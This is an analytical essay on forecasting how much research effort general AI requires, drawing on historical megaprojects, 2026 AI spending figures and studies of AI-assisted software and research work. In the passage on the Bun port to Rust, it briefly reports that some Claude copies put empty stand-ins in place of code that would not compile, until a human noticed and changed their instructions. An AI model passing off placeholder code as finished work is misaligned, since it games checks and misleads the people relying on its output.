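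Hanson suggests judging each side's concepts by how well they have worked before, especially in research on related problems. This could settle some disputes over which comparison to use. A category such as "large rail projects" has a long record of useful predictions, while "missing insights" and "the runway" have almost none. By this test, every estimate of the effort needed for general AI looks weak, including those based on Hanson's thousands of modules.

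He also missed something important when he took an outside view himself. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones, but the systems that followed could do a far wider range of tasks than any from those booms. There had been too few earlier booms to rule this out.

### Forecasters who saw insects

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, was less worried about the term than Kokotajlo was and saw no need to drop it. He wasn't sure whether people who forecast AI give past cases too much or too little weight overall, but he thought many of them had given past cases too little weight in one argument about insects.

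A few years earlier, people had often told him that AI systems were about as intelligent as insects and used about as much computation as an insect's brain. If so, AI might reach human intelligence once it had as much computation as a human brain, which could be soon. But researchers had compared machines to insects before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that computers had reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described the machines of around 1990 as insectlike, and in the 1990s Brooks ran a research programme meant to go from insect-level to human-level intelligence.

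In the 1970s, around 1990 and again in the 2010s, some experts thought AI had just reached the level of an insect. They can't all have been right. Garfinkel concluded that experts easily form this impression, so forecasters should have been slower to shorten their timelines because of it.

Another participant answered that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and that his broader point about weak hardware holding AI back looks good in hindsight. The participant also noted that newer work tries to measure AI systems against insects. Garfinkel agreed that the old cases count for less if the new comparison is careful and transparent.

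Much of the critics' case doesn't apply to his example, because its reference class is people's judgements about AI, so it doesn't require general AI to resemble another technology. Armstrong makes an exception for this use of the outside view because human biases tend to stay the same even when the technology changes.

Forecasters can use the same approach for effort. The Dartmouth organisers, Papert and Lenat all worked on AI and expected too much from a given amount of work. Their record is a reason to raise a low estimate from someone in the field, such as Carmack's. The record is too small to show by how much, and people may remember these projects because they fell so far short. Pessimists have a poor record as well. Hanson once suggested that software might take centuries to rival human abilities.

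Garfinkel also answers the charge of motivated reasoning. Picking convenient inputs for a model is as easy as picking a convenient reference class. When Alexander changed several of Cotra's assumptions, her median date moved by 13 years. Garfinkel suspects that people are naturally biased towards detailed causal arguments, because making them is more satisfying, looks clever, and doesn't require admitting how little one can predict. He accepts that people make the opposite mistake too, and suggests the slow early response to COVID-19 as a possible example.

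### What the forecasting research tested

The research behind the outside view covers a fairly narrow range of questions:

| Evidence | What people forecast | Time span | Similar past cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping and essay studies | When they would finish | Days or weeks | The same people's earlier tasks |
| Flyvbjerg's construction data | Cost relative to the planners' estimate | Years | Hundreds or thousands |
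| Tetlock's tournaments | Political and economic events | Mostly under a year | Many for some questions, few for others |
| Estimates for general AI | Total effort | Possibly decades | No finished case |

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They found that some people, whom they called superforecasters, were consistently better than others, and that these people often started from how often similar events had happened. But participants could get feedback within months, which nobody can get on a forecast for 2050. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

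Construction projects take longer, so they are a better test of long-range forecasts. But Flyvbjerg's method only corrects an estimate that planners have already made, and general AI has no design on which to base such an estimate.

Computer chips show how hard it is to judge the two methods even in hindsight. The speed of a single processor grew at a steady rate for decades, and anyone extending the trend would have expected that to continue. The trend broke down around 2004 because smaller transistors leaked current and produced too much heat. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) presents this as a success for the inside view, because the problem was foreseeable from the physics.

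Some readers asked whether anybody had predicted that chip speeds would stop growing. A researcher who looked into this for Muehlhauser found that the industry's published roadmaps had identified the leakage problems responsible early on and got their timing about right. But he found no example of anyone predicting that growth would stop, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still projected much faster chips.

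Forecasters can reasonably apply to AI the finding that detailed plans make people too optimistic, since AI projects are also planned by people. They have much less reason to assume that a particular frequency found in other technologies holds for AI. The research therefore supports widening the range of an estimate, and perhaps raising the estimate, more than it supports any single number for D.

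### Combining several comparisons

Muehlhauser suggests using several outside views, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for specific facts about the case. He prefers to say "an outside view" because "the outside view" implies there is only one and tends to end the discussion. Political forecasters who drew on many approaches did best in Tetlock's earlier study, which is some evidence for combining several outside views.

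It is hard to choose how much weight to give each reference class. *Combining forecasts* discusses predicting whether a book would stay in the top three of a list. The class with the most data was also the least similar to the book, so the essay scores each class on both its amount of data and its similarity. Davidson had the same trouble with mathematical conjectures, because he had good data on them but they were a poor comparison.

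For the effort needed for general AI, even the choice of average matters a great deal. If a forecaster treats the four figures in the first table as ordinary estimates and weights them equally, the results are:

| Type of average | All four comparisons | Without the thesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 78,000 person-years | 104,000 person-years |
| Geometric average | 3,900 person-years | 36,000 person-years |

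The geometric average treats a tenfold difference the same way at any size, so one very small case lowers it a lot. People can therefore keep arguing about weights and averages, but their disagreement becomes easier to see, and each of them can check how much it matters.

It is better to treat the weights as probabilities and keep the whole range. Someone might give a 10% chance that general AI takes about as much work as a thesis, 30% that it takes thousands of person-years, and 60% that it takes more than 100,000. The result closely resembles the broad priors Cotton-Barratt recommends, with more weight on some sizes than others.

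General AI may also resemble several past projects at once. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay described research in which predictions improved when the method allowed for combinations of computer models instead of assuming that exactly one was right. General AI could need a few insights, a large software system and a huge industrial plant. The total effort would then be the sum of the parts, which would be close to the effort for the largest one. People who compare general AI to a thesis and people who compare it to the Manhattan Project could each be right about a different part.

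### Four tests for a comparison

The dispute suggests four practical tests:

1. State the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes.
2. Include the failures, and count their effort as a lower bound.
3. Report how much the answer changes under other reasonable rules.
4. Say which difference between the cases would change the estimate.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a good test for them. One possible rule for choosing cases is "national programmes, launched between 1940 and 1990, to build something nobody had built before". A full list would be long, but five cases are enough for a demonstration. One is the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which cost about $1 billion from 1946 until President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The table uses Apollo's rate of $16,000 per person-year for the bomber and assumes $100,000 per person-year for the two computing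 programmes of the 1980s.

| Programme | Result | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | Succeeded | about 190,000 |
| Apollo | Succeeded | about 1.6 million |
| Nuclear-powered bomber | Cancelled | more than 60,000 |
| Strategic Computing | Fell far short of general intelligence | more than 10,000 |
| Fifth Generation | Missed its main goals | more than 4,000 |

The rule doesn't really pass the first test, because these cases were already familiar. Ideally, somebody else would write the rule and collect the list. A forecaster who looks only at the bomb would expect 190,000 person-years to be enough, but three of the five programmes never reached their goals, and their spending shows only that they needed more than they spent.

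The answer also depends heavily on the words "national programmes". Governments mostly set up such programmes for jobs they expect to be very large, so the rule selects cases partly by size, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate. Without those words, the class would include the image-recognition network of 2012 and the transformer, whose papers had three and eight authors respectively. The low end of the range would then fall to a few researcher-years, if the forecaster leaves out the earlier work those teams relied on.

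The difference most likely to change the estimate is whether people understood the basic science at the start. They did for the bomb and Apollo, but not for the two computing programmes. Understanding the science isn't enough, since the engineers on the nuclear-powered bomber understood reactors and still struggled to shield the crew without making the aircraft too heavy.

After these tests, the comparison supports only a conditional estimate. If researchers already know how to build general AI and most of the remaining work is industrial, the two successes suggest between 200,000 and 1.6 million person-years of labour of all kinds, though two cases are weak evidence even for that. If researchers don't yet know how to build it, the bomb project is a very poor guide to the total, and a forecaster would learn more by looking for Levin and Maas's signs of a runway than by adding more wartime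 programmes to the comparison.

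## What had been spent on AI by 2026, set against the comparisons

Forecasters can also test these comparisons against what people have already spent. If a comparison implies that $30 billion is enough, and companies have spent far more on relevant work without building general AI, the estimate was too low. By late 2026 the sums were large enough to test most of the estimates, but it is hard to say how much of the money went to relevant work.

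### Capital spending

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which is what they pay for lasting things such as buildings and computers. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year also grew:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
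| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Other counts are slightly lower. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, while a Turkish financial report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), gives $496.7 billion. The difference may come from how leased equipment is counted, and it is too small to matter here.

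Berg and Ho's figures for a national project imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. The middle of the October range, $730 billion, is 2.4% of that, though the true share is a little lower because GDP has grown since. This is about six times the 0.4% that the Manhattan Project took at its peak, and three times the 0.8% that all of NASA took during Apollo. The gap with the Manhattan Project is even larger in absolute terms, since the project cost a little over $30 billion in today's money. Amazon alone spent $75.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Times figures relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

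### Why the GDP comparison overstates the effort

Much of this equipment serves customers, so the spending does not amount to six simultaneous Manhattan Projects for AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Some of the money also goes to things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

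The bomb project also spent most of its money on industrial plant, so capital spending can be a fair comparison. But those plants had one purpose, so nearly all of their cost belongs to the bomb. If a data centre runs a chatbot for most of the day and trains a new model the rest of the time, only a small part of its cost belongs to research.

The companies also earn and spend their money all over the world. World GDP is very roughly $120 trillion, and $730 billion is 0.6% of that. But the $730 billion covers only four companies. SpaceX, which also builds AI data centres, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

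Finally, chips last for several years, so Berg and Ho spread their cost evenly over four and count only a quarter of a chip's price toward any one year of research. This matters most when spending is growing quickly. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, a third of what they plan to spend in 2026, so much of the equipment they have ever bought is nearly new.

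### What one laboratory spends on research

Research budgets are closer to the difficulty, D, than capital spending is. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company behind the Claude models filed in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to estimate where Anthropic's computing money went:

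| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

About two-thirds of the 2026 total went to research and internal use. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $12 billion a year on these, or 0.04% of US GDP, a tenth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

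This leaves out salaries, but the filing also allows a rough upper limit:

- Revenue of $16.29 billion plus an operating loss of $0.69 billion gives total costs of $16.98 billion.
- Serving customers cost $2.38 billion.
- Sales, marketing and partners cost $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).
- That leaves $11.4 billion for research and administration.

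Anthropic's research budget was therefore between $12 billion and $23 billion a year, or 0.04% to 0.07% of US GDP. Its rivals publish less detail, but five laboratories at the top of that range would together spend nearly 0.4% of GDP. Research on the most advanced AI may well be taking about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, but it probably isn't taking six times as much.

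Adding these budgets to the capital spending above would count some money twice. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its payments help cover the cost of data centres already in the first table.

Anthropic has committed to spending much more in the future. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals in the filing to roughly $800 billion, with some running until 2036, and estimates that the largest five would cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered. Anthropic can leave some of these deals early. The deals show how much money is available for AI, but nobody has done the work yet, so they can't show that any amount of work was too little to build general AI.

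### Counting the people

Nobody has a reliable count of the researchers working on general AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, but this counts all staff, including lawyers and salespeople. Even so, a company of that size puts in 7,550 person-years, the middle estimate for a ten-million-line software system, in about 17 months.

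If a third of these employees are researchers and the world has ten such organisations (both numbers are guesses), the organisations would together supply about 18,000 researcher-years every year. That is more than the high estimate of 15,000 for the whole Manhattan Project.

Counting the whole field makes the estimate almost seven times larger. The AI Index counted about 242,000 AI papers from 2023. If each took half a researcher-year, the field did 121,000 researcher-years of work that year, more than the 100,000 assumed in the earlier worked example for all work to date. But many of these papers apply AI to a particular problem, such as reading medical scans, and it isn't obvious that they bring general AI any closer.

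Converting money into people is even less reliable. Anthropic spends $17.9 billion a year on computing, which would pay for about 90,000 researcher-years at $200,000 each, or 17 times the number of people who work there. Its computing spending is about $3.4 million a year per employee, while the Manhattan Project cost about $170,000 per person-year in today's money, including its plants.

Probably the most important difference between AI research and the projects people compare it with is that AI research spends far more money per person-year of work. A single laboratory could pass the Manhattan Project's total in dollars in two or three years, but at its present size it would need 36 years to pass the total in person-years, counting workers of all kinds.

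### Whether such sums were beyond private means

Levin and Maas suggested in 2020 that a Manhattan-scale effort, at about $80 billion a year, would use 10 to 100 times the resources of existing AI projects. They thought this was "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and that only a few of the richest states could pay for it. In 2026 each of the four companies planned to spend more than that, and Amazon planned to spend almost three times as much. Each company's planned spending also exceeded the $122 billion that Berg and Ho give for the same share of a larger economy.

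Levin and Maas were clearly wrong about how much companies could raise. They could fairly reply that they meant a project aimed only at building general AI, and no company is known to have spent $80 billion in a year on that. But they seem to have missed that unfinished AI could earn money. The bomb was worth nothing until it worked, so only a government would pay for it. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in six months for systems that few people would call general AI, and that money paid for most of its research.

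There may still be a limit to what the private sector can spend, and the four companies seem to be getting close to it. In the first nine months of 2026 they generated $498 billion in cash, almost exactly what they invested. A year earlier they generated $144 billion more than they invested. Google and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares. Finance.ua reports that three of the four spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, and that the group lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing its results. If general AI needs several times more money than this, companies will have to borrow heavily, find much more revenue or turn to governments.

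Levin and Maas also treated small budgets as a sign that the field had not reached the runway, and their evidence was good at the time. They cited an estimate that OpenAI had spent $12 million on computation to train GPT-3, less than the combined price of a fully loaded F-35's missiles and its pilot's helmet.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by 2026. But large budgets are weaker evidence for a runway than they look, because a data centre can pay for itself by serving customers even if nobody builds general AI. Small budgets may also have been weak evidence, because if Brockman is right that text models will reach AGI, the field already had the main idea in 2020 and most investors hadn't noticed.

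### Barak's limit of $100 billion

The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) that a system that costs more than $100 billion to train may never be built. For comparison, he noted that the Large Hadron Collider cost less than $5 billion to build.

He estimated the cost of training from the number of parameters, the adjustable settings in a neural network. A network with ten times as many parameters also needs about ten times as much training data, so it costs about 100 times as much to train. He put the computation for GPT-3 at $5 million and rounded its size to a tenth of a trillion parameters. A network with X trillion parameters then costs

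$5 million × 100X²

Barak guessed that general AI would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters. On his figures, that would cost $50 billion at the low end and $5 trillion at the high end. The cost passes $100 billion at about 14 trillion parameters, so most of the range was unaffordable.

His prediction hasn't really been tested. No company is known to have spent $100 billion training a system, and Anthropic's entire computing bill for half a year was less than a tenth of that. But the comparison with the collider is out of date, because Anthropic spent more on training, research and internal use in six months than the collider cost.

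Prices have changed even more. Training a network with 100 trillion parameters would take a million times the computation of GPT-3, or about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, which is the upper estimate for Berg and Ho's national project. At the chip prices they assume, and with chips that last four years, the hardware for that run would cost roughly $100 billion. Barak's estimate, which he said was based on 2022 hardware, was $5 trillion. Better chips and lower-precision arithmetic explain much of the fall, and he may also have started from the price of renting chips, which is higher than the cost of owning them. So even if no one will pay more than $100 billion, the amount of computation that money can buy keeps rising.

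### What failure would show

If nobody has built general AI yet, the spending so far suggests a lower bound on D. The industry has spent more than the $1.5 billion of labour estimated for a large software system, and more than the roughly $30 billion that the atomic bomb cost. Both figures are therefore probably too low as totals for general AI, unless the money went to the wrong work.

That exception is a large one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that D is smaller than the effort so far, and a 60% chance that companies have been doing the right kind of work. If both were true, general AI would already exist. Its absence leaves two possibilities:

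- D is smaller than the effort so far, but the work was wrong: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- D is larger than the effort so far: 0.5

The chance that D is smaller falls from 50% to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. It would fall only to 44% if the forecaster had given the work a 20% chance of being right.

Someone who thinks current methods are a dead end learns little about D from the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on them. Sutton, for example, thinks fundamentally new ideas are needed, so he can still consistently hope that a small laboratory will succeed. People who think the large companies are on the right path have to give up small estimates of D sooner, because they believe the money was spent on the right methods.

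Supporters of the Manhattan Project comparison can also reply that their estimate covers only the final stage, which began recently or hasn't begun. This is reasonable, but it makes the comparison hard to test, because they can keep choosing a later start date for that stage.

Some of the money also hasn't had time to produce anything. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and the four companies still planned to spend $232 billion in the last three months of the year. Engineers then have to install the equipment and train models on it. The absence of general AI in October 2026 would therefore mostly be evidence about spending in 2025 and earlier.

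### Whether somebody has already succeeded

If somebody has built general AI, the same spending gives a loose upper bound instead. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending over their whole history at more than $2 trillion, which includes many years of spending on offices, warehouses and ordinary servers.

Research counts towards D no matter who pays for it, and customers have paid for most of Anthropic's costs. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has spent very little, because it still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised. This is true of its investors' money, but using his figures to estimate D could make the bound far too low.

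Which of the two bounds applies depends on how general AI is defined, and in September 2026 people disagreed about whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified. Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation and made up of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation puts around every model, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus disputed that it is.

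Barak had listed several things that people mean by AGI, and they lead to different conclusions about the same money:

| What counts as AGI | Position in late 2026 | What the spending gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing exams, IQ tests and a Turing test | Largely achieved | An upper bound on D |
| Working as well as an above-average employee in many industries | Disputed | Either, depending on who is right |
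| Replacing or radically changing the work of a large share of people | Not yet achieved | A lower bound on D |

His list also included consciousness and superintelligence, which he thought were too speculative to put numbers on. He considered the first meaning more of a parlour trick than intelligence.

General AI is a stricter standard than his second meaning because it covers virtually any cognitive task, so a high score on puzzles can't show that a system meets it. Hiring is better evidence. Anthropic has some of the best AI systems and can use them more cheaply than its customers can, yet it employed 5,300 people in September. Companies are slow to reorganise, and some of those people do work that the law or customers require a person to do. But if software could already do virtually all of their other work at no greater cost, a company short of computing power and the money to buy it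 would have a strong reason to employ far fewer of them.

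## How the estimates change when AI systems do part of the research

All the comparisons so far count human work. A forecaster who says that general AI needs another 100,000 researcher-years usually assumes that researchers will do everything themselves, as they did on the past projects. AI systems now do some of the work of building better AI systems, so the same job may take fewer researcher-years.

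### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose that N researcher-years of work remain, and that AI makes people s times faster at a share p of it and no faster at the rest. The human time they need is then

N × (1 − p + p/s)

If N is 100,000 and AI gives a 10-fold speed-up on half the work:

- The half without AI still takes 50,000 researcher-years.
- The other half takes 50,000/10 = 5,000.
- The total is 55,000, so the overall gain is 1.8-fold.

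Even an infinite speed-up on that half would only double the overall pace. To get much more, AI has to help with nearly everything:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain from a 10-fold speed-up | Overall gain from an infinite speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

In the log-uniform example, the next 100,000 researcher-years had a 15% chance of success. If AI made each of those years as productive as 1.8 years without it, the chance would rise to about 22%. That gain is useful but small compared with the uncertainty about how much research is needed.

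The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. They might instead run many experiments that used to take too long to program, which would raise the gain. They also have to check what the AI produces, which lowers it.

### Project length as a threshold

Many forecasters use the time horizon to judge how much of the work AI could take over. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A 50% horizon of two hours means a system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

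METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

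Forecasters then choose a project length as a threshold and estimate when the horizon will reach it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) applies this method to an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut the 80% horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's tasks were far too short to show whether either figure is right.

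He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, because METR's revised trend was faster and new models had kept up with it. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new rate, so it probably explains less than half of the change.

The date depends surprisingly little on the threshold if the horizon grows steadily. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that with a doubling time of 125 days, the 80% horizon would reach one month in February 2029. Extending that calculation gives:

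| Threshold for the 80% horizon | Date |
| --- | --- |
| One month | February 2029 |
| One year | Spring 2030 |
| Three years | Late 2030 |
| 100 years | Summer 2032 |

The longest threshold is 1,200 times the shortest, but the horizon reaches it only three and a half years after reaching the shortest. Kokotajlo's date is almost two years earlier than the date in the one-year row, partly because his model allows the doubling time to shorten.

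That assumption is open to serious criticism. In one version of AI Futures Project's 2025 model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. METR's data at the time covered only 11 models, too few to show that growth follows such a curve. The project has since replaced that model, and in August it added methods that use revenue and how much AI speeds up developers.

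### Whether a long project is a bundle of tasks

Steve Newman doubts that an AI system can become able to do large projects just by getting better at longer tasks. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he compares two projects of his own. In 2005 he and two friends spent four months (one person-year of work) building Writely, which became Google Docs. Some parts were hard, such as letting several people edit a document at once, but the team could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up.

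Newman's next example, Scalyr, took roughly 100 person-years. It analysed huge amounts of log data to help companies find faults in their web applications, and it ran on thousands of servers. The engineers couldn't keep up by fixing faults one at a time, so they had to find patterns and remove whole categories of fault with a single change. When their largest customer left, they spent months working out a new strategy and years carrying it out. Newman writes that he could never have done this in 2005.

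He argues that people who finish one part of a project learn things that change how they do the rest. An AI system that forgets each task when it ends can't do this. He therefore thinks AI won't fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years or more.

When he wrote, the best systems had a 50% horizon of about two hours, which left around 16 doublings. At seven months each, these would take until the start of 2035, and he allowed a few more years for AI to become reliable. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours leaves about 14 doublings. At four months each, these would take until autumn 2030, again before any allowance for reliability.

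Other forecasters think that long tasks need few new skills. Newman quotes an unpublished draft which argues that once an AI system can plan, divide up work and correct its mistakes, it can handle longer tasks by repeating the same skills. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) similarly argues that in software engineering (SWE), a system that keeps noticing and fixing its own errors can carry on indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of task length should be easier than the last.

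This is convincing for work where errors are easy to see, but less so for a decision like Scalyr's change of strategy, because a company may not find out for years that it chose badly.

The right threshold may also be much lower for AI research than for software engineering. A language-model researcher replied to Newman that the average research project takes three to four months, and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. He expected that by 2028 AI could do projects that would take two or three researchers three to six months. This is 0.5 to 1.5 researcher-years, far below Newman's threshold. But somebody still has to choose the projects and interpret their combined results, and Newman thinks this kind of work is missing from the list of tasks.

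These thresholds are not estimates of the difficulty, D, because a system that can finish a thesis-sized project might still have to finish thousands of them to build general AI.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 an AI system did a job that would once have been a sizeable software project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program he created that developers use to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and after 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on every platform.

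The semi-detached COCOMO formula makes this look astonishing, but most of that impression comes from a poor comparison:

| Way of doing the work | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Writing 535,496 new lines, according to COCOMO | 285 |
| Translating them by hand, according to Sumner | 3 |
| Translating them with Claude | 0.04 |

The first two rows differ 95-fold because translating a program is much easier than designing one, not because of AI. The last two differ about 68-fold, a figure that depends on Sumner's guess that three engineers would have needed about a year.

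The saving in money was much smaller. Claude's work would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices, while three person-years cost $600,000 at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier. The project cut the labour about 68-fold, but it cut the total cost, including Sumner's time, only about 3.5-fold. A forecast in researcher-years would therefore show a far larger change than one in dollars.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge of Claude. But the result does seem to work. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), all since fixed. The 11 days don't include the later security reviews and repairs.

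A port is also an unusually easy case, because the old program's developers had already settled nearly every design question. Its tests, which made more than a million checks, were written in a language that didn't have to change. When some copies of Claude put empty stand-ins in place of code that wouldn't compile, Sumner noticed and changed their instructions. By contrast, nobody has a working general AI to translate, or a set of tests that would show when one was finished.

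Redwood Research found the same contrast between kinds of work. In March 2026 it guessed that the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its own system did roughly 3 to 12 months of useful work on large projects of this kind. On a hard AI research problem, the system made only a few days to just over a week of progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

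### Code written and software released

Most software projects don't come with a finished version to copy, so broader studies are better evidence about the overall gain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product:

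| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If AI had made writing code 17.3 times faster and sped up nothing else, the formula at the start of this section would give a 1.3-fold gain when writing code is about a quarter of the work. This is a rough reading, since more lines of code don't always mean more progress. But one of Newman's readers similarly said that AI wrote over 90% of his code without speeding up his work, because writing code was a small part of it.

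Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be worse, or users may take time to find them.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3 in April 2026.

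Some of that rise could have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate of AI's effect is 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less.

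Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't increase, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses many kinds of fault.

The firm therefore avoided part of the limit in the formula by handing the slow step to AI as well. Other organisations may be doing this less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI-written changes than for other changes. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap.

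### Research questions without a known answer

Software output is still only an indirect guide to research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Newman, tested research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

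The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Other AI systems criticised their drafts and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

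Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, the result suggests that AI can take over a large share of the hours in a research project while people still make the decisions that determine whether it succeeds.

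### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

The arithmetic so far treats AI's help as fixed, but better AI could speed up the research that improves it further. Cunningham and eight co-authors (2026) work through simple models of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a METR note on the paper (2026), two of them warn that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, which has caused a lot of confusion. Some feedback clearly exists already, but it is much harder to know whether it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

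Suppose the next doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research and each doubling makes the AI work twice as fast, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. If each doubling needed three times as much research as the one before, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow down even though the AI kept getting faster at research.

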